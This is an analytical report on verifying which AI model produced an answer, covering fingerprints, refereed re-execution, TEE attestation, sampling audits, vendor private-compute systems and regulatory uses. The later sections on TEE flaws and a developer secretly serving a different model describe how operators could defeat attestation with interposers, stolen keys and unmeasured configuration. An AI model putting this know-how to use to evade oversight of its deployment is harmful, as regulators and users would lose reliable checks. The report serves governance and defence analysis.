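### Running the model again

A verifier with the weights can run the model again and compare the answers, but two machines that both run the model correctly may give slightly different answers because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs round in a similar way, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on the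 hardware and on how many requests they process together.

Fingerprints allow for these differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves a compact record of the largest values in the model's final internal state. Song gives its size as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier processes the prompt and answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again, and checks that its own values are close enough to the recorded ones. In tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, and it worked across different types of GPU.

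*DiFR* (2025) offers two versions. One compares the generated tokens, using the same random seed as the operator. It needs no changes to ordinary serving software, but it takes 5,000–10,000 tokens to give a reliable result, which applies to the batch as a whole. The other compares internal values and can detect small changes in precision from as little as one token, without the seed.

These methods take little compute and don't require trusting a chip maker, but they don't suit customers of a closed model, who have neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt. They are more useful to an auditor whom the company trusts with both.

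### Several servers and a referee

In refereed computation, several servers run the same model, and a referee settles any disagreement between their answers without repeating the whole calculation. *Verde* (2025) first narrows the dispute to one step of inference or training, then to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee can then recompute that operation to see which server was wrong.

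This works only if honest servers get identical results, so Verde comes with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. According to Song, this software makes inference take 58–98% longer on one GPU. With two servers, the total computation would be about 3.2 to 4 times the ordinary amount, far less than a full zero-knowledge proof requires.

At least one server must be honest, because if all of them give the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle. Like any scheme in which several operators run the same model, this one suits open models better than secret ones, because a company that ran every server itself to protect its weights could easily make them all give the same false answer.

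### Receipts and the case against TEEs

A signed receipt adds less overhead than any of these methods but proves the least. It shows that the operator claimed to have run a certain model, and as Song points out, the operator is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A receipt is still useful if other evidence later shows that the claim was false, because the operator cannot deny having made it.

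Song objects that TEEs move trust to the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels. They also tie the operator to particular GPUs and leave out other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Solberg adds that anyone can check a cryptographic proof at any later time, without the weights.

The record of attacks on TEEs strongly supports the first objection. An operator that owns a server can attach an interposer and forge a quote, but access to the hardware does not help it forge a zero-knowledge proof, whose validity depends only on the mathematics. Proofs based on hash functions, such as those of Sable and FlashProve, also avoid the elliptic-curve signatures that a quantum computer could forge.

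Proof systems can have bugs too. If the checking program leaves out one necessary equation, an operator might be able to prove a false answer. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its machine-checked protocol and its running code all match. But developers can fix a checking program with an update, whereas fixing some TEE flaws requires new processors.

The main argument for TEEs is speed. If a TEE reduces throughput by 3%, a service that uses 1,000 GPUs needs about 31 more. Proving everything with FlashProve would take about 72,000 more, because its overhead is about 72 times the normal GPU time. A TEE can also sign answers from the ordinary floating-point model, keep the model's weights secret, and protect the prompt from the operator, whereas an operator that produces a proof normally has to see the prompt.

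The difference in cost seems decisive for ordinary traffic but matters much less for a few important answers. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a disputed medical or legal decision, provided the operator used the whole-number version of an open model.

### Checking a random sample

An operator can sign every answer in a TEE while an auditor re-runs a few of them. Suppose that the operator cheats on 1% of its answers and the auditor checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of picking an honest answer, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

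$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If an operator cheats on 1% of its answers, an auditor who checks 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of catching it. That chance hardly depends on the total number of answers, so it holds even for a service that gives a million answers a day, where 300 checks cover only 0.03% of them. If the operator cheats on just 0.1% of its answers, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. If only one answer in the million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch an operator that routinely substitutes a cheaper model to save money, but it will probably miss a single important false answer.

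The operator must commit to all its answers before the auditor chooses the sample, or it could correct the ones chosen. The comparison also has to be accurate. If it detects only 80% of false answers, the chance of catching the operator falls from 95% to 91%. If it wrongly rejects one honest answer in 1,000, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks, so the auditor should investigate a failed check before accusing the operator.

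TEE signatures and re-execution work well together. The signature stops the operator from giving the auditor a different prompt later. Re-execution can expose the use of a stolen key to sign a cheaper model's answer, because that answer probably won't match what the advertised weights produce.

With a closed model, the re-runs could take place in a TEE, as in *Attestable Audits*, but on the auditor's own server. The auditor then controls the hardware, so the company can't use an interposer to falsify the result. The risk is instead that the auditor will attack the TEE to steal the weights.

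Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the re-runs. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each would take about 46 minutes on one H100, but with the default setting the proofs would check only 300 tokens in total. The operator would also have to serve the whole-number model to all its customers, because it could not know in advance which answers the auditor would choose.

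## Is attestation enough when the party being checked owns the machines?

Whether attestation is enough depends on who might want to lie and who has the server. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes remote attestation as a way for users to verify that their own workload runs unmodified in a genuine TEE. There, the user supplies the program and someone else supplies the hardware. When a regulator checks an AI developer, the developer supplies the program and may also own the hardware, in which case the party with a reason to lie has the best opportunity to attack the chips.

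| Relation | Who holds the hardware | What a successful lie is worth | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer and a rented cloud | The cloud provider | One customer's secrets, at the risk of losing many customers | Software and physical attacks, but with little motive |
| A user and an AI service | The service or its cloud provider | Private conversations, or the savings from a cheaper model | Mostly software attacks for one rogue employee, physical ones too for the whole company |
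| A regulator and an AI developer | The developer, or a cloud provider that it pays | Permission to sell a model that would fail its audit | All known attacks, if the developer owns the servers |
| Two states under an agreement | The state under inspection | A military or economic advantage | All known attacks, plus legal power over companies and staff |

TEEs are best suited to rented cloud machines, because the customer built the software and knows which measurement to expect. Biderman and colleagues designed their chat system for this case. They trust the chip makers but not the cloud provider or the data centre's operators. However, their demonstration ran on Azure with closed virtual-machine code, so its users still had to trust Microsoft.

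A user of a consumer service is in a weaker position, because the company being checked usually wrote the app that does the checking. But millions of people have the same app, so researchers can examine it, and the company would struggle to hide a check that always passes.

### What Apple, Google and Meta let outsiders check

Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) to process prompts from phones. Google paid the security company NCC Group for 100 person-days of review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, conclude that the system protects users well against rogue employees. They also write that outsiders could get the data only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it.

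Google could copy users' prompts without attacking any hardware. The user's phone trusts a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the private half. Keystore uses that key on behalf of a server only if another Google service, Borg Prime, has checked the server's attestation. Google could make Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies every prompt, and the phone would not detect the change. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip that processes readable data can add a way to extract it. Their review did not cover the AMD platform.

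Outsiders can read a ledger in which Google publishes hashes of the programs its servers run. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google's own description of the system, leaves it to later releases to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence itself.

Meta's Private Processing, which summarizes WhatsApp messages, gives outsiders more to check. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the app compares each server's measurement with a log that another company, Cloudflare, keeps. The log covers model weights as well as programs, so if Meta openly replaces a model, it leaves a record. Requests also pass through an outside relay that hides the user's address, which makes it hard for Meta to send one chosen person to a rigged machine. Meta would have to compromise the service for everyone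 instead.

These protections work only if the measurement covers everything that matters. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues that the security company found before launch, eight of them severe:

- The servers loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used those files to run other code inside the TEE, with the attestation still valid.
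- The measurement also left out the tables that describe a server's hardware, which a hostile hypervisor could have used to read protected memory.
- The app believed whatever security version the firmware reported, when it should have checked AMD's certificate.
- The attestation report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have kept reusing its report.

Meta fixed all four flaws. It fixed the last by adding a nonce from the TLS connection, the same link that Sardar and colleagues later found open to relay attacks. An attacker could exploit any of the four without opening a server, so an operator that wants to cheat will probably look for mistakes like these before it buys an interposer.

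Trail of Bits also had Meta restrict which processors the system accepts, because AMD's protection doesn't fully cover physical attacks. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized servers in an outside log. That blocks keys stolen from other people's machines, but Meta chooses which servers go on the list and has physical control of them. Meta also acknowledges that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its links to other GPUs. Meta relies partly on the speed of those connections to make them hard to tap.

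When Apple started Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it made the chips, wrote the software and ran the machines in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software and to let researchers work with live servers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. For any component that could leak user data, at least two independent makers must vouch for the software.

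By moving its servers to another company's building, Apple gives up physical custody of them and would probably need Google's help to attack them. Google's and Meta's users lack this protection. The rule about two makers protects users less if one is Google, because Google makes the Titan chip and has physical access to the other chips. Apple also still decides which software its devices will accept, so users rely on researchers to read what Apple publishes.

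### Who offers attested answers to customers?

Businesses mostly reach AI models through programming interfaces (APIs), where attestation has arrived more slowly. Ansari examined May 2026 documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that none offered TEE-protected inference through its API. Google and Amazon rented out machines with TEEs, so the obstacle was a business decision rather than a lack of technology.

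OpenAI has since begun to change this. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes it as keeping prompts and answers inside attested hardware that OpenAI cannot see into. The product is still in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

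Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a design for confidential inference. Anthropic's business privacy scheme, announced in September 2026, instead stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in the same month. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that Cohere plans to release the full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't leak data.

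These products are mainly meant to keep prompts secret. A customer can be sure that nobody else reads a prompt and still not know which model answers it. Microsoft comes closer to addressing this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes an Azure service that runs a model in a TDX machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

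Anthropic and Google sign blocks of their models' reasoning so that their own APIs can recognize the blocks when a customer sends them back. Outsiders cannot use these signatures as independent proof, because each company holds its own signing key.

Phala offers receipts backed by TEEs. Its page for GPT-5.5, *OpenAI* (2026), lists a receipt number for each answer, an attestation report for the gateway, and an attested connection to the next server. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so Phala presumably forwards prompts to OpenAI. If so, a receipt can show what passed through Phala's gateway, but not which model OpenAI ran.

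Smaller providers have offered attested inference for longer, and their record in November 2026 was poor. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an attacker breached a Phala server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. At NEAR AI, another provider, an attacker exploited flaws in software that ran inside the TEE. Attestation could not have prevented the second breach, because the chip measured the flawed software correctly.

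Few people check such software. Miller found only one professional audit of the programs underlying these services, from 2025. Volunteers do much of the other checking, and four of their reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that would have let anyone who controlled the servers of Venice, a reseller, read the answers.

Phala's failure lost it the traffic from OpenRouter, a marketplace that had sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November. A provider that depends on customers' trust can therefore lose a lot of business, although this case involved a security lapse discovered by chance, not a deliberate lie about a model.

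### What could regulators and treaty partners use it for?

No current rule on AI computing power requires attestation of answers. The thresholds that Ansari surveyed, such as the EU AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup> operations, count only the computation used to train a model, not to run it. Ansari therefore rated the readiness of twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use. A second person independently rated seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Ansari rated TEE attestation "near-term", meaning that companies could deploy it in two to three years. Certificates for individual answers, which correspond to signed inference statements, were rated "requires R&D", or five to ten years.

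The second rating seems too pessimistic. Researchers have already built prototypes that sign answers in less than a millisecond, and the remaining work is mostly product development and standards. The first rating is about right for a service that customers can buy, given OpenAI's test.

Ansari also rated each method against four kinds of adversary at three levels of capability. One kind is a deployer, the party that serves the model, which might lie about the model's identity. Ansari rated TEE attestation adequate against a medium-capability deployer but only partly effective against one with a state's resources. None of the twenty methods was rated adequate at that level, and seventeen were rated inadequate.

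These ratings deserve some caution. Ansari rates TEE attestation as adequate against a more capable deployer but not against a low-capability one, which makes little sense. The "adequate" rating is also hard to reconcile with the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026, since a medium-sized company can easily afford DDRop's $159 interposer. Ansari rates provider signatures on reasoning and tool calls even higher, but they offer no protection if the dishonest deployer has the signing key.

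Regulators could also use TEEs to collect reports without reading people's prompts. Ansari points out that monitoring every request would legally resemble surveillance of communications. AI platforms already count the tokens in each request for billing. A program in a TEE could sign those counts, or sign a statement that it applied a required safety filter, and reveal nothing else. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, an automated system reviews content, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Signed counts would still miss any computation done outside the TEE.

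The most developed regulatory proposal is *KNOX*, which Duddu and colleagues built around the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings for testing AI before it goes on sale. The Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox. The authorities must give a company written proof of what it did there, protect its trade secrets, and cooperate across borders. An attestation quote suits these requirements because regulators in several countries can check the same evidence without seeing the weights or trusting one another.

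*KNOX* excludes attacks that need physical access, and it assumes that the models are open and come from trusted public sources. A company that tests its own secret model on its own servers meets neither condition. A regulator could host the sandbox itself, but the company would then have to trust the regulator not to steal the weights, as with *Attestable Audits* on an auditor's server.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* does not address this problem. It allows a public agency to run the evaluating model itself, and treats this as a simplification that leaves the attestation requirements unchanged. But a rejected applicant who suspects the agency of using an unapproved model would then have to rely on attestation from a server the agency holds.

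Ansari includes international agreements among the settings for these methods. A treaty could set up a certification authority that both sides recognize, which no single country can do alone. This might reduce each side's distrust of the other's chip makers, if both could inspect how the authority works. Deciding whose evidence counts would still be complicated, because a request may start in one country and go to a company based in a second, with chips from a third and a data centre in a fourth.

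### A developer that secretly serves a different model

Suppose a developer passes a safety audit with model A and then serves model B, which costs less to run or has weaker safeguards. The regulator has published the hash of A's weights, and every answer carries a signature over the hash of the weights that produced it.

Supporters of attestation argue that it makes this lie much harder. Without a TEE, one engineer could switch the models by changing a setting. If the engineer tried this with a TEE in place, the approved program would sign B's hash, and anyone who checked would see the mismatch. Altering the program would change its measurement. The developer could look for something the measurement doesn't cover, such as the configuration files in Meta's case, but a good auditor may find the gap first. Attestation therefore works well against a lone employee, or a company that is willing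 to cut corners but not to attack its own hardware.

Critics answer that the developer has the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees, and that using it costs very little. Take an invented service with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, at $2 per GPU per hour. Serving model B saves a third of the computation, or about $6,700 an hour. Fitting a DDRop interposer to every server would cost:

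$$1{,}250 \times \$159 = \$198{,}750$$

The savings would cover the parts in about 30 hours. Stealing keys would need even less equipment. A TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes per server, so one team could extract the keys from all 1,250 servers in about 313 hours, then sign anything in any server's name. A list of approved machines would not help the regulator, because the stolen keys would belong to machines on that list.

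The critics are clearly right about the cost of equipment. The greater risk for the developer is that many people would have to know about the deception. Technicians would have to open hundreds of servers, and engineers would have to modify the hypervisor and keep model B running out of sight. Any of them could tell the regulator. With attestation, cheating requires a conspiracy rather than a quiet change of settings, which matters more for a company with thousands of employees than for a small one whose founders run the servers themselves.

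Supporters also argue that attestation leaves evidence. Even a forged signature commits the developer to a specific claim about the model, the prompt and the answer. If an auditor who holds A's weights later reruns the prompt and finds that A could not plausibly have produced the signed answer, the developer cannot blame a routing mistake, because the approved program would have signed B's hash if it had loaded B by accident. The developer could still claim that an outsider stole its keys, but it would have to explain why its own customers received the false answers.

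This argument depends on someone re-running a sample of the answers. If nobody does, the developer can serve model B for years with valid signatures. Re-running also needs a sensitive test when B is a lightly modified version of A, because the two will give similar answers to most prompts. Fingerprints of the model's internal values can detect such changes. Faking the fingerprints would probably require running model A anyway, which would remove much of the saving from serving B.

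The third argument for attestation is that regulators can combine it with inspections. An inspector who arrives without warning might find interposers in the servers. Inspections are much less useful against stolen keys, since a copied key leaves nothing in the server to find. A regulator gains more by changing who holds the machines, for example by requiring the developer to run the audited model in an independent company's data centre. Sealed enclosures and evidence of location also become useful, because the developer doesn't control the building. To cheat, the developer would have to corrupt the host company, whose other customers would have good reason to leave if they found out.

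Developers might accept such an arrangement partly for their own benefit. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that a TEE can protect a model's weights, because a thief has to break the same defences that protect users' prompts. A developer that relies on TEEs for this has a reason to want them to resist physical attacks, but that reason doesn't extend to protecting the regulator from the developer itself.

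Independent custody is harder to arrange between two states. The inspected state can pressure any company within its borders, so guards from both sides would have to watch the declared servers together. Even then, the state could run model A honestly on those servers and model B on others that it never declared. Attestation provides no evidence about undeclared servers, so finding them would take other sources, such as records of chip sales and electricity use.
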